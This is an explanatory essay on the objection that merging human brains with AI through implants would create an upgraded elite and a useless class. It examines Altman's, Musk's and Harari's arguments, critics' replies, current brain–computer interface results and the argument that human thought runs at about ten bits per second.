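# The objection that merging humans with AI would create an enhanced elite and leave most people behind

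## What merger with AI means and why technology leaders propose it

Merger with AI is the proposal that people should join their minds to AI systems so closely that the two think and act as one. This would usually require a brain–computer interface (BCI), a device that links the brain to a computer by reading signals from the brain or sending signals into it. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, and Elon Musk, who founded the implant company Neuralink, have both argued that people will need something like this to keep machines from surpassing them. The historian Yuval Noah Harari and other critics object that a costly upgrade would split humanity into a superior few and a majority that nobody needs.

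### What the devices do, and for whom

The best-known BCIs read from the brain. In January 2024 Noland Arbaugh, who is paralysed from the neck down, became the first person to receive Neuralink's implant. According to *The Merge*, Vance's profile of Arbaugh for LIFE magazine, a surgeon removed a circular piece of his skull, and a robot sewed fine threads carrying electrodes into his motor cortex, the part of the brain that directs movement. When Arbaugh thinks about where a cursor should go, neurons in the motor cortex fire, the electrodes pick up the signals, and software uses them to move the cursor.

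Writing to the brain means stimulating neurons, and doctors have done it for decades. Columbia Engineering's *Brains and machines* describes cochlear implants, which convert sound into electrical signals and send them into the brain, and deep-brain stimulation, which uses electrical pulses to help control Parkinson's disease. Both are a long way from delivering a fact or a line of reasoning. Full merger requires information to flow in both directions. Someone who can only send commands from the brain to an AI, however fast, still has to take in the answer through eyes and ears like everybody else.

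Companies are working on both reading and altering brain activity. Subsense, a start-up in Palo Alto, wants to send charged nanoparticles into the brain through the nose and control them with magnetic coils in a cap, so that they either stimulate neurons or read their activity. It is still experimenting on mice, according to *AI visionary Ray Kurzweil is joining a Silicon Valley startup* (Oreskovic, 2026). Merge Labs, which Altman co-founded, is exploring ultrasound to detect what neurons are doing, with proteins that would strengthen the signal. Mikhail Shapiro, another co-founder, told Core Memory in *OpenAI and Sam Altman Back A Bold New Take* that ultrasound could also alter brain activity.

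Another distinction is between treatment, which restores an ability lost to illness or injury, and enhancement, which raises the abilities of a healthy person. Arbaugh's implant is treatment. Stanford's *Brain implants could be the next computer mouse* quotes Neuralink's first stated goal, which is to give people with paralysis "their digital freedom back". But the company has always been open about pursuing enhancement later. Dawn's *Musk shows off progress on interface linking human brains to computers* reported that at Neuralink's 2019 presentation, a neurosurgeon on the team described a longer-term aim of implants safe enough for healthy people to choose, and that Musk wanted the procedure to become as easy as laser eye surgery.

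Sumner Norman, also a co-founder of Merge Labs, told Core Memory that "restoration and augmentation live on a continuum", since the technologies that restore lost functions will eventually create new ones. This is plausible as a claim about hardware, but it obscures a difference in social effect. The same device narrows a gap between people when it goes to Arbaugh and widens one when it goes to a healthy executive. Some buyers already want augmentation. *Boosting Your Brain With a Chip Carries a Price* (Olson, 2026) reports that Alexandr Wang, who leads Meta's work on superintelligence, wants to put off having children until Neuralink or something like it can augment their intelligence.

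### The argument for merging

Stripped down, the leaders' case has three premises and a conclusion:

1. AI will surpass unaided humans.

2. People who cannot keep up with AI will lose control over their future, or at least any useful part in it.

3. People who join with AI can keep up with it.

Conclusion: people should merge.

Altman set out a version in December 2017, in a blog post, *The Merge*. On the first premise Altman is flatly confident: "unless we destroy ourselves first, superhuman AI is going to happen". The second premise rests on a picture of rival species. If two species both want to dominate the planet and only one can, they will come into conflict, so a merge is "probably our best-case scenario", and people should want a single team whose members all care about each other's well-being. The alternative in the post is that humanity serves as the "biological bootloader for digital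 intelligence" and then fades away. (A bootloader is the small program that starts a computer and hands over to the main software.)

Hudson (2017) pointed out in an early reply, *We're not in the merge*, that this assumes the machines will want to bring us with them. A second difficulty, closer to the subject of inequality, is that the rival-species argument also applies to enhanced and ordinary humans. Altman's opening paragraph names both AI and "a genetically enhanced species" as things that might surpass ordinary humans. If a gap in intelligence and a shared desire for dominance lead to conflict, then people who have merged and people who have not could also come into conflict. Putting humans and AI on a single team, as Altman proposes, would avoid this only if practically everyone merged.

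Musk has argued for merging with AI more often than anyone, though his emphasis has shifted. In Dubai in February 2017, he compared human typing, at about 10 bits per second, with a computer's trillion bits per second. Teslarati reported him saying that a fast interface to the brain "maybe solves the control problem and the usefulness problem". The control problem is whether people can keep AI doing what they want, and the usefulness problem is whether people have anything left to contribute. The following year, Musk warned that humans could end up like other primates, confined to small corners of the world. Axios' *Elon Musk* reports that interview and also describes a political aim for Neuralink, a "democratization of intelligence" that would keep governments and large corporations from holding a monopoly on it. In 2019, his argument no longer depended on hostile machines. "Even in a benign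 AI scenario, we will be left behind," he said in remarks reported by Verdict, adding that a fast enough interface would give people "the option of merging with AI".

The argument depends most on its third premise, which gets the least support. Musk argues that people are slow at getting information in and out of their heads, so a faster channel would let them work with AI as partners. But a faster channel would not make the brain more intelligent. In *Elon Musk on AI* (July 2026), an interview with The Economist, Musk said that the gap between AI and humans will be vastly greater than the gap between AI and chimpanzees (he presumably meant between humans and chimpanzees), and that humans are unlikely to be in control in ten years. If the gap is anything like that large, it is hard to see what the human half of a merged mind would contribute. He also said his philosophy was "Let's enjoy the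 ride", which sounds as if he has stopped counting on premise 3, although Olson had reported in January that he still planned to ramp up production of Neuralink's chips so that people could keep pace with superintelligence.

Ray Kurzweil, the inventor and Google researcher who has predicted a merger of humans and machines for decades, has a different motive for merging. He joined Subsense as an adviser in September 2026. Oreskovic reports that at the event where the company announced this, Kurzweil said "we want to merge [the smartphone] with the brain", described external devices as a barrier that slows people's access to AI, and said that the point of being human is "to go to greater frontiers, expand who we are". His argument does not need premise 2, because it would still apply if AI threatened nobody. The difference in motive has some bearing on inequality, since people who want to merge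 out of curiosity, unlike those who want to merge out of fear, can wait until their neighbours can merge too.

### Money and advocacy in 2026

Work towards a merger has continued since 2017. On 15 January 2026 OpenAI announced an investment in Merge Labs, whose $252 million of seed funding also came from Bain Capital, the games entrepreneur Gabe Newell and others. OpenAI's *Investing in Merge Labs* (2026) gives the lab's mission as "bridging biological and artificial intelligence to maximize human ability, agency, and experience", and notes that Altman is a co-founder in a personal capacity. In its own statement, reprinted in Live Forever Club's *Merge Labs*, the lab promises to restore lost abilities and to expand what people can "imagine and create alongside advanced AI". To do this, it wants to raise the bandwidth and brain coverage of BCIs by several orders of magnitude while avoiding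 implants in brain tissue.

The tone is much milder than that of Altman's 2017 post, and neither text mentions species, dominance or survival. Both say that the technology is for anyone, and Shapiro told Core Memory that the goal is something "usable by as many people as possible". Altman's own public language has shifted in the same direction. In May 2026 he wrote that OpenAI wants tools to "augment and elevate people" and does not want to build entities that replace them. The Nation (2026) contrasted this statement with the 2017 post.

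D. Scott Phoenix, a venture capitalist who sold the AI company Vicarious to Alphabet, still makes the argument in its older and starker form. In a talk at the TED conference in Vancouver in April 2026, Phoenix compared merging with AI to an event about two billion years ago, when one cell took in another that became the mitochondrion, the part of a complex cell that supplies its energy. Phoenix thinks humans should do likewise and "eat the AI", the phrase TED uses to advertise the talk, *Why humans should merge with AI*. But bacteria that never merged still do well, and mitochondria gave up nearly all of their genes and any independent life. A merger can therefore be a great success for the combined organism and still go badly for one of the parties.

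According to the Politico article *Silicon Valley Wants to Put a Chip in Your Brain* (McHugh, 2026), Phoenix also told the audience how merger would spread: "Someone you work with will get it first." Phoenix predicted that others would hold out for a while, as they did with smartphones, and then give in because "the advantages of integration will be hard to compete with". Phoenix told McHugh, "We either get on the train, or we are left behind".

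### The objection and its premises

Phoenix means this as a prediction that everyone will merge with AI. It also closely describes what critics fear, which is that a colleague will get the upgrade first and gain an advantage that people without it cannot match. Joe Allen, a conservative writer whom McHugh quotes, says the industry has told a generation to look forward to being "pets to the machines or to billionaires with machines".

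The objection is that if merging with AI greatly raises ability and only some people can do it, those people will pull away from the rest in wealth and power, and eventually become a different kind of being. Nobody will need the work or service of the rest any longer, so they will be unable to close the gap or make anyone close it for them.

Two sentences can hide a lot of assumptions, and these hide at least six:

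- Ability: joining a brain to AI gives a healthy person large and useful advantages over someone who merely uses AI.

- Price: merger stays too expensive for most people for a long time.

- Delay: people who get it late, or get a worse version, do not catch up.

- Bargaining power: rulers and employers stop needing the unmerged majority, which then loses what it could once obtain in return for its work, service or consent.

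- Control: the power that the majority loses goes to the enhanced people, and does not go instead to the companies that own the technology or to the AI systems themselves.

- Equal rights: legal equality and public provision fail to prevent the split.

The objection can hold even if some of these assumptions are only partly true. For instance, a low price won't help latecomers much if the first users have already secured their position, though even a long delay does little harm if latecomers can catch up completely. The objection does depend on the assumption about control. If that is false, most people may still end up powerless, but the enhanced will not be the ones in power.

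Technology leaders who propose merging have already conceded part of this objection. Premise 2 of their own argument is that people who cannot keep up will lose control or relevance. They need that premise to show why merging is urgent, so they can hardly say that people who do not merge will be all right. Musk's forecast to The Economist of an age of abundance in which "anyone can have anything they can think of" would offer those people only material comfort, and it makes merging look optional. The natural response is to promise that nobody will be excluded, and both Musk's talk of democratization and the Merge Labs statement do so. Phoenix makes a similar promise. According to Recall's *Why Humans Should Merge with AI* (2026), a summary of Phoenix's TED talk, Phoenix told the audience that the future has to be shared by everyone or no one will have it. Whether the leaders can keep this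 promise depends mostly on the price of the technology and how long it takes to reach everyone.

One could also reject premise 2, and with it the claim that people must either merge with AI or lose. Susan Schneider, a philosopher who directs a centre on AI and the mind at Florida Atlantic University, takes roughly this position. She told McHugh that the logic of merging in order to survive is "very twisted", and that developers should build AI in ways that protect privacy and help people flourish. If that is possible, people do not need to merge with AI to avoid being left behind.

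### Implants and assistants

The strength of the objection also depends on what counts as merging, and advocates use the word loosely. In his 2017 post, Altman counted both electrodes in the brain and a very close friendship "with a chatbot" as forms of the merge, and wrote that it had begun with phones and social media feeds. In a June 2025 post quoted in TechRadar's *We are past the event horizon*, he wrote that the merge "happens slowly". Musk calls the phone a "tertiary layer" on the mind, and according to Recall's summary, Phoenix points to people who store numbers in their phones instead of remembering them.

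The objection applies fully to an implant. Someone has to pay for the device and the procedure, some people will have it years before others, and the bodies of those who have it will be able to do things that other people's cannot. The parts of the objection about price and ability seem much weaker when applied to constant use of an AI assistant, because a person without a subscription can take one out tomorrow and nobody's brain has been altered.

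But the loose sense of "merger" also weakens the advocates' case. The purpose of merging was to let humans keep pace with superhuman AI, and being close friends with a chatbot is no reason to think they will. An advocate who cites cheap phones to show that everyone will be included, and brain implants to show that inclusion will be worth having, is using "merger" in two different senses.

The objection also applies, at least in part, to the assistant. Its provider can sell a better model to those who pay more, or withdraw the service. If employers come to prefer the assistant working alone, the user loses bargaining power whether or not anyone has surgery.

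## Harari's argument for a split between upgraded and useless people

The idea that humanity might divide into two kinds is much older than brain implants. In H. G. Wells's novel *The Time Machine* (1895), a traveller to the far future finds two human species. The Eloi, who descend from the leisured class, are pretty and helpless. The Morlocks, who descend from the workers, live underground, tend the machines and eat the Eloi. In *Remaking Eden* (1997), the Princeton molecular biologist Lee Silver imagined a similar split in America after rich families had spent generations buying extra genes for their children. Their descendants, the "GenRich", run the economy while the "Naturals" do low-paid service work, and eventually the two groups can no longer have children together.

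In both stories, the lower group still has a job. The Morlocks feed and clothe the Eloi, whom they eat, and the GenRich need people to serve them. But in Harari's version, the people at the bottom do no work that anyone needs.

### How the argument developed

*Death Is Optional* (Harari and Kahneman, 2015), a conversation between the historian and the psychologist, covered most of the argument before Harari's book *Homo Deus* came out in English. Harari started from medicine's shift from healing the sick to upgrading the healthy. Healing is egalitarian, he said, because it assumes a norm of health and tries to bring everyone up to it. Upgrading has no such norm, so it "is by definition an elitist project". That doesn't follow, because a government could set a norm for upgraded memory and pay to bring everyone up to it, much as governments did with literacy, which was once limited to an elite.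 Harari needs only the weaker claim that nobody will have a strong reason to do so.

Kahneman asked whether there would be strife, since people without work can still kill people. Harari answered, "Once you are superfluous, you don't have power," and said that medieval peasant uprisings all failed because the masses were not powerful then. He made a similar point about countries, saying that China missed the Industrial Revolution and largely caught up 150 years later thanks to cheap labour. He said a country that falls behind in the next revolution, which will produce bodies and minds, will have no such chance, because "cheap labor will count for nothing".

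Harari could have made more of the remark about China, which suggests why latecomers might never catch up. Poor people and poor countries have usually become richer by working, and automation would take away the work they depend on to do so.

In an extract from *Homo Deus* that the magazine Letras Libres ran in October 2016, Harari (2016) added an answer to people who expect the price of upgrades to fall. His example is a genetic test that the actor Angelina Jolie had taken, which cost $3,000 at a time when a billion people earned less than a dollar a day. He grants that such tests will get cheaper. But new and expensive procedures keep appearing, so the elite will always be a couple of steps ahead, and any upgrade that everyone can afford will simply become the baseline that the next treatments try to beat. Harari is treating ability as a positional good, something whose value to its owner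 depends on having more of it than others have. If that is right, the price-decline reply, the answer that enhancement will reach everyone because information technology rapidly gets cheaper, misses the point. (Kurzweil is its best-known advocate.)

This argument is only partly right. A better memory helps people remember things even if their neighbours have one too. A permanent lead of two steps is also not the same as a growing lead. How much the lead matters depends on the size of each step, and Harari gives no reason to expect large steps.

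In the extract, Harari also argues that a split in ability would be worse than a split in wealth. He thinks liberalism can tolerate billionaires in castles and peasants in huts because it values their experiences equally and gives each of them one vote. Wealthy theatregoers pay hundreds of dollars to see *Les Misérables* and sympathise with a man jailed over a loaf of bread. Harari doubts that superhumans with fundamentally different experiences would feel similar sympathy for ordinary people. He may be underestimating sympathy, since people already feel it for animals, but it has done little to help most farm animals.

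*Homo Deus* also supplied the terms people now associate with the argument. *The rise of the useless class* (Harari, 2017), another extract from the book, describes a class of people with no economic, political or even artistic value, which "will not merely be unemployed — it will be unemployable". Harari cited an estimate by the Oxford researchers Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne that 47 percent of US jobs were at high risk from algorithms within 20 years. That estimate does not show that people who lose those jobs could never work again. For that claim, Harari relied on a separate argument, that new jobs will not help if computers do those better as well.

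Harari made this argument most fully in a talk in New York in February 2017, available in Carnegie Council's *Homo Deus* (2017). He warned that new technology could turn economic inequality into biological inequality and split people into "biological castes", social classes with real differences in physical and mental ability as well as in wealth or law. He said an elite would upgrade itself through bioengineering and brain–computer interfaces, while another class would have "no military or economic usefulness and, therefore, also no political power". He came closest to discussing a merger with AI in an interview that month, in MPR News' *Are cyborgs in our future?*, where he said that the coming decades may see "humans actually merging completely with their smart phones and computers".

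The following year, Harari (2018) left the upgraded caste out of *Why Technology Favors Tyranny*, an essay for The Atlantic. He still expected that a useless class might emerge by 2050 and lose its political power along with its economic value, and he added that surveillance could make the same people easier to monitor and control. The elite in this essay are people who own data and command algorithms, not superhumans. Harari worried instead about "downgraded humans misusing upgraded computers", and by 2026 he was warning about AI itself.

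### The argument in premises

Harari never set the argument out formally, but his statements fit together like this:

1. Upgrades will give healthy people large and real advantages in ability.

2. Upgrades will be expensive at first, so only a small elite will get them.

3. Those who get them early will pull ahead, and the gap will be almost impossible to close.

4. Automation will make most people unnecessary to the army and the economy.

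5. People who are unnecessary lose their political power.

Conclusion: humanity will split into an upgraded elite and a useless class.

Harari offers little defence of Premise 1, despite its importance. He told Kahneman that as a historian he was in no position to say whether the technologies were realizable. In *Homo Deus* he points out that "relatively small changes in genes, hormones and neurons" turned *Homo erectus*, who made flint knives, into *Homo sapiens*, who makes spaceships (quoted in a New York Times review reprinted in Malay Mail, 2017). That is a decent reason to think that biology allows for large gains, but not to expect them from electrodes. In the interview that MPR News carried, Harari also argued that methods for repairing memory in people with Alzheimer's disease could very likely upgrade the memory of healthy people. Some treatments do work this way, but many don't,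 such as glasses, which do nothing for people who already see well.

In premise 2, Harari claims only that upgrades will cost a lot "at least at first", which is true of almost any new medical device. The argument therefore depends mostly on premise 3, which Harari usually supports by saying that the rich will then really be more capable than everybody else. That reason is not enough, because a richer neighbour's better brain does not by itself stop anyone from buying the same implant five years later. Something else has to stop them, such as a lack of money, a lead that keeps growing, or a government with no interest in helping. Premises 4 and 5 can explain why people would lack the money and why the government would have no interest in helping, so premise 3 is a good deal stronger with automation than without it.

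The list leaves out the objection's assumptions about equal rights and control, and Harari's own descriptions vary on control. At the Carnegie Council, he described the elite as humans enhanced by technology. *How humans might divide into a superclass and a useless class* (Smith, 2016) reports that at a London event in September 2016 he described them as humans who *control* the technologies. These could be different people, because a lawyer who rents an implant from a company is enhanced but doesn't control the technology, and the company's owner may not have an implant.

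### Two processes and four possible societies

Premises 1 to 3 concern upgrading, and premises 4 and 5 concern automation. Either process could happen without the other. Harari acknowledged at the Carnegie Council that an extremely unequal society could come about "even without bioengineering and things like that". One reviewer excerpted in Book Marks' *Homo Deus* reads expendable humans and a self-upgrading elite as separate futures, with a third in which everyone joins a hive mind. In his article for The Guardian, available as Madan's *We can witness the most unequal societies in history*, Harari explicitly links upgrading and automation, writing that "the two processes together" may produce a small class of superhumans and a massive underclass.

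Upgrading and automation are each a matter of degree, but treating them as simply happening or not happening gives four cases.

If both happen, the result is the society that Harari describes. He says developing countries resemble a long train whose first-class passengers already live like people in rich countries, while hundreds of millions in third class do not. In the twentieth century, the elites had to look after the people in third class because they needed them as soldiers and workers. Once the elites no longer need them, he argues, the most efficient and ruthless strategy may be to uncouple the third-class carriages. To compete with South Korea, Brazil might need a handful of superhumans more than it needs millions of healthy labourers.

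Harari's argument requires AI to become good enough to replace ordinary people but not upgraded ones. In the *Homo Deus* extract, the superhumans go on providing crucial services to a system that cannot understand them. But in the Guardian article he concedes that once AI is smarter than even the elite, "all humanity could become redundant". The two-class society therefore lasts only while AI stays between the two levels, unless the elite can keep improving along with AI. Advocates of merger promise that this is possible, and Harari's argument, at least in its full form, depends on that promise, which is their most doubtful premise.

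If upgrading happened without automation, there would still be castes, but the lower one would drive the trucks, staff the hospitals and fill the army. This is close to Silver's world of GenRich and Naturals. The upgraded might well treat everyone else with contempt. But ordinary people could strike, and employers and governments would have some reason to upgrade them, since a more capable worker is worth more. In the Atlantic essay Harari writes, "It is much harder to struggle against irrelevance than against exploitation." The lower caste here would face exploitation, which people have often managed to reduce.

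If automation happens without upgrading, nobody is biologically superior to anyone, but power can still concentrate in a few hands. The Guardian article gives the example of the UK's truck, taxi and bus drivers. Thousands of them each hold a small share of the transport market, and they can shut the system down if the government does something they dislike. Thirty years later, every vehicle drives itself, and a single corporation owned by a handful of billionaires controls the algorithm. The billionaires hold this power without needing to be any cleverer than the drivers were.

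This is the most difficult case for anyone who wants to use Harari's argument against merger. The majority ends up powerless without anyone merging with AI, so banning brain implants would not have prevented it. To count as an objection to merger, the argument has to show that merging would make the outcome worse than automation alone would. It could, because an elite with real mental superiority would be harder to outwit and overthrow, and would have a better excuse for ruling. But this is a more limited objection than the claim that merger would create a useless class, since on Harari's own account automation can create one without merger.

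If neither process happens, the future looks roughly like the present, with implants for patients, AI as a tool that people use at work, and the usual kinds of inequality. Both processes can stop partway, so the real future could lie somewhere between this outcome and the other three.

### Possibilities and choices

Harari presents the split as a possibility in nearly every version of the argument. He told Kahneman that it was "not a prophecy". According to Smith, he called it "a distant possibility" in London, though he thought the two classes might evolve into different species. At the Carnegie Council he said that he was describing possibilities and that "we can still do something" about them. He usually illustrates the point with a satellite picture of Korea at night, with the South full of light and the North dark. The two countries had the same history and access to the same technology,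 but they chose to use it differently.

Harari seems more confident about technological change than about its political consequences, which he leaves open. In the Carnegie Council discussion, he said that AI would fundamentally change the job market this century, a prediction he was "willing to stand behind". He also thought it very likely that *Homo sapiens* as we know it would disappear within a century or two.

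In *We had better understand what is happening and make up our minds*, a further extract from *Homo Deus*, Harari calls his prediction "less of a prophecy and more a way of discussing our present choices". He cites Karl Marx as an example of how a prediction can change the outcome. Marx predicted that workers would overthrow capitalism in the leading industrial countries, but, Harari writes, "Marx forgot that capitalists know how to read". Alarmed by the prediction, capitalists improved workers' lives and brought them into the political system, and the revolution never came to Britain, France or the United States.

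The story fits badly with premise 5. By Harari's account, the capitalists gave way because they feared the workers, and he also says that rulers of the time needed healthy workers and soldiers. An elite would neither fear nor need a useless class, so it could read *Homo Deus* and change nothing. If the precedent offers any hope, it is to people who act while they still have bargaining power. Harari seems to see this in the Atlantic essay, where he describes voters in 2016 as frantic to use their remaining political power before it is too late.

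### Would the inequality be new?

Reviewers of *Homo Deus* disagreed about how seriously to take Harari's argument. O'Connell (2016), in *Superhuman after all*, found the passage about upgrading a few superhumans and neglecting everyone else "horribly convincing". Prospect (2016) judged the book "not wholly persuasive" and thought Harari exaggerated the philosophical significance of recent science. The New York Times reviewer in Malay Mail cautioned that an argument can look seamless "and still contain lots of dropped stitches". Harari's argument has such a gap between premises 2 and 3.

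Simon Underdown, a biological anthropologist at Oxford Brookes University, made a more specific criticism in a review of *Homo Deus* for Times Higher Education. Underdown (2016) argued that technology has always had unequal effects, and gave the example of HIV, which was in effect no longer a problem for Western medicine but was still a death sentence in Africa. Underdown therefore considered what Harari describes "merely a magnification" of a familiar pattern, not a paradigm change.

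Harari would answer that past inequality did not extend to ability. Medieval aristocrats claimed superior blood, but the average duke was no more talented than the average peasant. In the Guardian article, he says that by 2100 the rich might really be more talented, creative and intelligent than people who live in slums.

Harari overstates how superficial the old inequality was. Underdown's own example is biological, since access to HIV drugs determined who lived and who died. (By 2016 millions of Africans were in fact taking the drugs, but they had got them years later than patients in rich countries, and many people had died waiting.) Malnutrition and disease have also stunted poor children's growth for centuries, and can harm their mental development. A peasant's child who went hungry may well have grown up less able than a duke's, whatever their abilities at birth.

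Harari is right, though, that upgrades would differ from these cases. Hunger keeps people below what a human body can ordinarily do, so food, medicine and schooling can close most of the gap. But however well a society feeds and teaches people, they will not catch up with those who have been upgraded beyond ordinary human ability unless they get the upgrade too.

But his word "castes" suits genetic upgrades much better than brain implants, because people are born into a caste. Edited genes can pass from parent to child, and if edited and unedited people stopped having children together, they might in principle become separate species. Brain implants are not inherited. The Guardian article warns that the grandchildren of Silicon Valley tycoons might become a superior biological caste, but if the tycoons' advantage came from a chip, each grandchild would need a new one and would inherit the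 money to buy it. Rich families already pass on advantages in this way through expensive schools. Harari treats genetic engineering and brain–computer interfaces as two routes to the same upgraded elite, and for his purposes in *Homo Deus* perhaps they are. For merger with AI, Underdown's description is closer to the truth. Merger would magnify existing inequality, possibly enormously, but each generation would have to pay for its own upgrades.

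Juan Enriquez, an investor who writes about genetics, made the opposite complaint in *The Misguided Pessimism of “Homo Deus”* (2017), a review for proto.life. He argued that Harari pays too much attention to algorithms and too little to biology. Enriquez thinks that redesigning the body could produce several human species, some of them fit to live on other planets, and that this need not end in "disaster and enslavement". This is a fair reply to the claim that difference must lead to domination. It is a weaker reply to premises 4 and 5, because people whom nobody needs on Earth gain little if others can live elsewhere.

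Other critics object to the word "useless". National Review argued that no human life is ever meaningless or worthless, and that unenhanced people would still be able to love. Harari could in principle agree, because his definition concerns what people are worth to armies and economies. But he invited the complaint by telling Kahneman that such people would be "basically meaningless, worthless". The objection also doesn't refute his political point, because people can love and be loved and still have no way to make a government pay for their hospital.

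### Who makes the objection now

The closest successor to Harari's argument in 2026 is probably the conservative writer Joe Allen's remark about people becoming pets to machines or to billionaires with machines. Allen leaves open whether the machines or the billionaires would be in charge, while Harari, in talking of superhumans, tends to assume that they would be.

*Tech oligarchs on the brain*, a 2026 editorial in a Norwegian medical journal, raises a related worry about the power of the men who own or fund implant companies, among them Musk, Altman and Jeff Bezos. It warns that a few owners will gain control over data from everyone else's brains, as they already have over data from social media. It cites a 2024 survey of 30 neurotechnology companies in the United States, 29 of which set no limits on the type or amount of neural data they could collect from users. The editorial does not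 predict an upgraded caste, and its concern is with what happens to people who get the implant, whereas the danger in Harari's 2017 version was that most people never would.

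## How much a brain interface adds to ability

Going without an implant is a serious loss only if implants make people much more capable. Harari left the question of whether they do to scientists and engineers, and nearly all their evidence comes from patients. It shows that an implant can restore part of a lost ability, but it is far from showing that one can raise a healthy person's ability above the normal range.

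### From an attempted movement to a sentence

In March 2026 BrainGate, a consortium that has tested implants in people with paralysis since 2004, announced a new typing system. Brown University's *Brain computer interface enables rapid communication for two people with paralysis* (2026) describes how it works. Microelectrodes read signals from the motor cortex, as in Arbaugh's implant, while the participant looks at a QWERTY keyboard on a screen. Each letter corresponds to a finger and a position (up, down or curled). When the participant tries to make the movement, a computer translates the signals into a letter. A language model then corrects the text by predicting which words the person meant.

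Two people used the system at home, after calibrating it with as few as 30 sentences. One typed 110 characters, or 22 words, a minute, with 1.6 percent of words wrong. That person has a spinal cord injury and can still speak, according to Scientific American's *Brain implant allows people who are paralyzed to type using their thoughts*. The other, who has the nerve disease ALS and cannot speak, typed more slowly. An earlier BrainGate implant, which decoded attempted handwriting, had reached 90 characters a minute.

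Users still compose a sentence in the ordinary way, then spell it out on the screen by trying to move one finger after another. With speech implants, which are faster, they try to say the sentence instead. Gordon and Seth (2024) report in *Ethical considerations for the use of brain–computer interfaces for cognitive enhancement* that paralysed users went from 15 words a minute in 2021 to 78 in 2023.

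Cursor control is usually measured in bits per second. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. Three volunteers in a 2017 Stanford study reached 1.4, 2.2 and 3.7 bits per second with earlier implants, according to Popular Science's *39% of electrodes work after second ‘successful’ human Neuralink implant*. ElonX's *How does Neuralink measure the performance of its interface?* reports that Arbaugh had reached 9.51 by July 2024. Tesla North's *From Paralysis to Neuroscience* (2026) reports that by January 2026 several Neuralink users had passed the 8 to 10 bits per second that the company considers typical of able-bodied people using a mouse, and that one of them got above 10 in his first week.

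If these figures are right (they are Neuralink's own, relayed by fan sites), a few paralysed people can now point at things on a screen slightly better than most people can. That is impressive, but results depend heavily on the test, so scores from different pointing tests can't be compared directly. In *Comparison of Point-and-Click Performance Between the Brainfingers BCI and the Mouse*, the mouse scored only about 5 to 6 bits per second, and Brainfingers, a headband that needs no surgery, scored below 0.5. Pointing is also a small part of what people mean by ability.

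### Why healthy people are still waiting

In November 2026 the US Food and Drug Administration allowed Neuralink to start a pivotal trial, a late-stage test that can support an application to sell a device. Silverman reports in *Elon Musk’s Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain* that more than 30 people had taken part in the company's work by then and that the implant remains experimental. China is slightly ahead on approvals. Bettelheim (2026) reports in *Brain implants fuel U.S.-China bioscience rivalry* that in spring 2026 China's regulator cleared what is thought to be the first brain-computer interface for commercial use, a device to restore hand movement after spinal cord injury.

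The hardware is still unreliable. Bettelheim writes that many implants fail within their first year. When Musk described the first two patients' implants in 2024, only 10 to 15 percent of the electrodes were working in Arbaugh's and 39 percent in the second patient's. Gordon and Seth write that implanted electrodes tend to detach and move around, which can damage the surrounding tissue, and that inflammation is hard to prevent. A person who cannot use a keyboard may reasonably accept these problems, but anyone else would be risking brain surgery for something a keyboard already does.

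No one has yet shown that an implant has made a healthy person more capable. The trials on Neuralink's *Clinical Trials* page are for people with paralysis, severe speech impairment or severe vision impairment, and the vision trial has not begun. Musk defended starting with patients in a 2024 interview (Lex Fridman Podcast, *Transcript for Elon Musk*). He said that because the risk can never be zero, the first users should be those with the most to gain, and augmentation could follow once thousands of people had used the device for years with minimal risk. He also wants to give paralysed users a faster connection than healthy people have, saying "While we're in there, why not?" If that works, the first people to exceed normal ability will be patients rather than the rich customers in Harari's account.

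Gordon and Seth expect progress towards enhancement to be slow. The best implants have around 1,000 electrodes, each of which picks up signals from a few neurons, and the human cortex has about 16 billion neurons. More electrodes will help, but the larger obstacle is that nobody knows which pattern of brain activity to change in order to improve, for example, a healthy person's memory, which probably does not depend on any single group of neurons. Machine learning may partly overcome this problem, because it can find useful patterns in brain signals without a theory of what they mean. Bettelheim reports that AI is already reducing the time needed to fit a device to a patient. Still, Gordon and Seth suspect that the first enhancements will be mundane, such as controlling a phone.

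### Musk's bandwidth argument

Musk expects far more than that because of bandwidth, the amount of information a connection carries per second. He told Fridman that people communicate less than one bit per second, averaged over a whole day. In his account, the brain spends much of its effort squeezing concepts into a few syllables or keystrokes, which the listener then has to unpack, and a lot is lost in the process. An AI might communicate at terabits per second, and for it, dealing with a human would be "like talking to a tree". He thought Neuralink might reach a megabit per second within five years.

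The argument depends on people having finished thoughts faster than they can speak them, which a faster connection would let them express. If thoughts form at about the speed of speech, most of the connection's extra capacity would go unused.

Musk's own numbers weaken his argument. People can speak at well over one bit per second, so if they average less than one, they must be silent for most of the day. They are asleep, busy or have nothing to say, and an implant wouldn't change that. The implant he predicts also wouldn't close the speed gap between people and AI. A terabit is a million megabits, so a person with the implant would still be a million times slower than the AI.

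He conceded that having to compress an idea may be good for people because it forces them to work out what matters. With a higher data rate, he said, they would probably become "far more verbose".

### Ten bits per second

The best-known reply is *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, by the Caltech neuroscientists Zheng and Meister (2024). They collected measurements of how fast people perceive, decide and act, and found that most were around 10 bits per second. They calculate these rates by counting the different outcomes a person could have produced in a given time, ignoring variations that make no difference, such as how hard a typist hits the keys.

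Typing shows how the sum works. An advanced typist produces 120 words a minute, or two a second, and a word has about five characters. English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit, since a reader can often guess the next letter. So:

2 words per second × 5 characters per word × 1 bit per character = 10 bits per second

Because this measure could reflect the speed of people's fingers rather than their minds, Zheng and Meister also looked for tasks in which people take in information before acting on it. In blindfolded speedcubing, competitors inspect a scrambled Rubik's cube, put on a blindfold and solve it from memory. The cube has about 4.3 × 10¹⁹ possible arrangements, or roughly 2⁶⁵, so knowing the arrangement takes about 65 bits. One record-holder took in those 65 bits in about 5.5 seconds, or 12 bits per second. Cubers also tend to spend about as long inspecting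 the cube as turning it, which suggests that their hands aren't what limits them. Memorising a shuffled pack of cards gives a similar result. A pack has about 2²²⁶ possible orders, and the 2018 record was 12.74 seconds, or about 18 bits per second.

Ten bits per second is only a rough figure. Zheng and Meister's table lists rates from about 5 bits per second for memorising binary digits to as much as 45 for reading and 50 for recognising objects at a glance. But a factor of five hardly matters in this dispute, because the senses take in about a billion bits per second and Musk is hoping for a million.

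Zheng and Meister call the belief in a much faster inner life "the Musk illusion". At any moment a person could think any one of about a thousand things, which feels like thinking them all at once, but the thoughts come one at a time. They predict that Musk's brain would communicate with a computer at about 10 bits per second through any interface, so a telephone would work as well for him as a brain interface.

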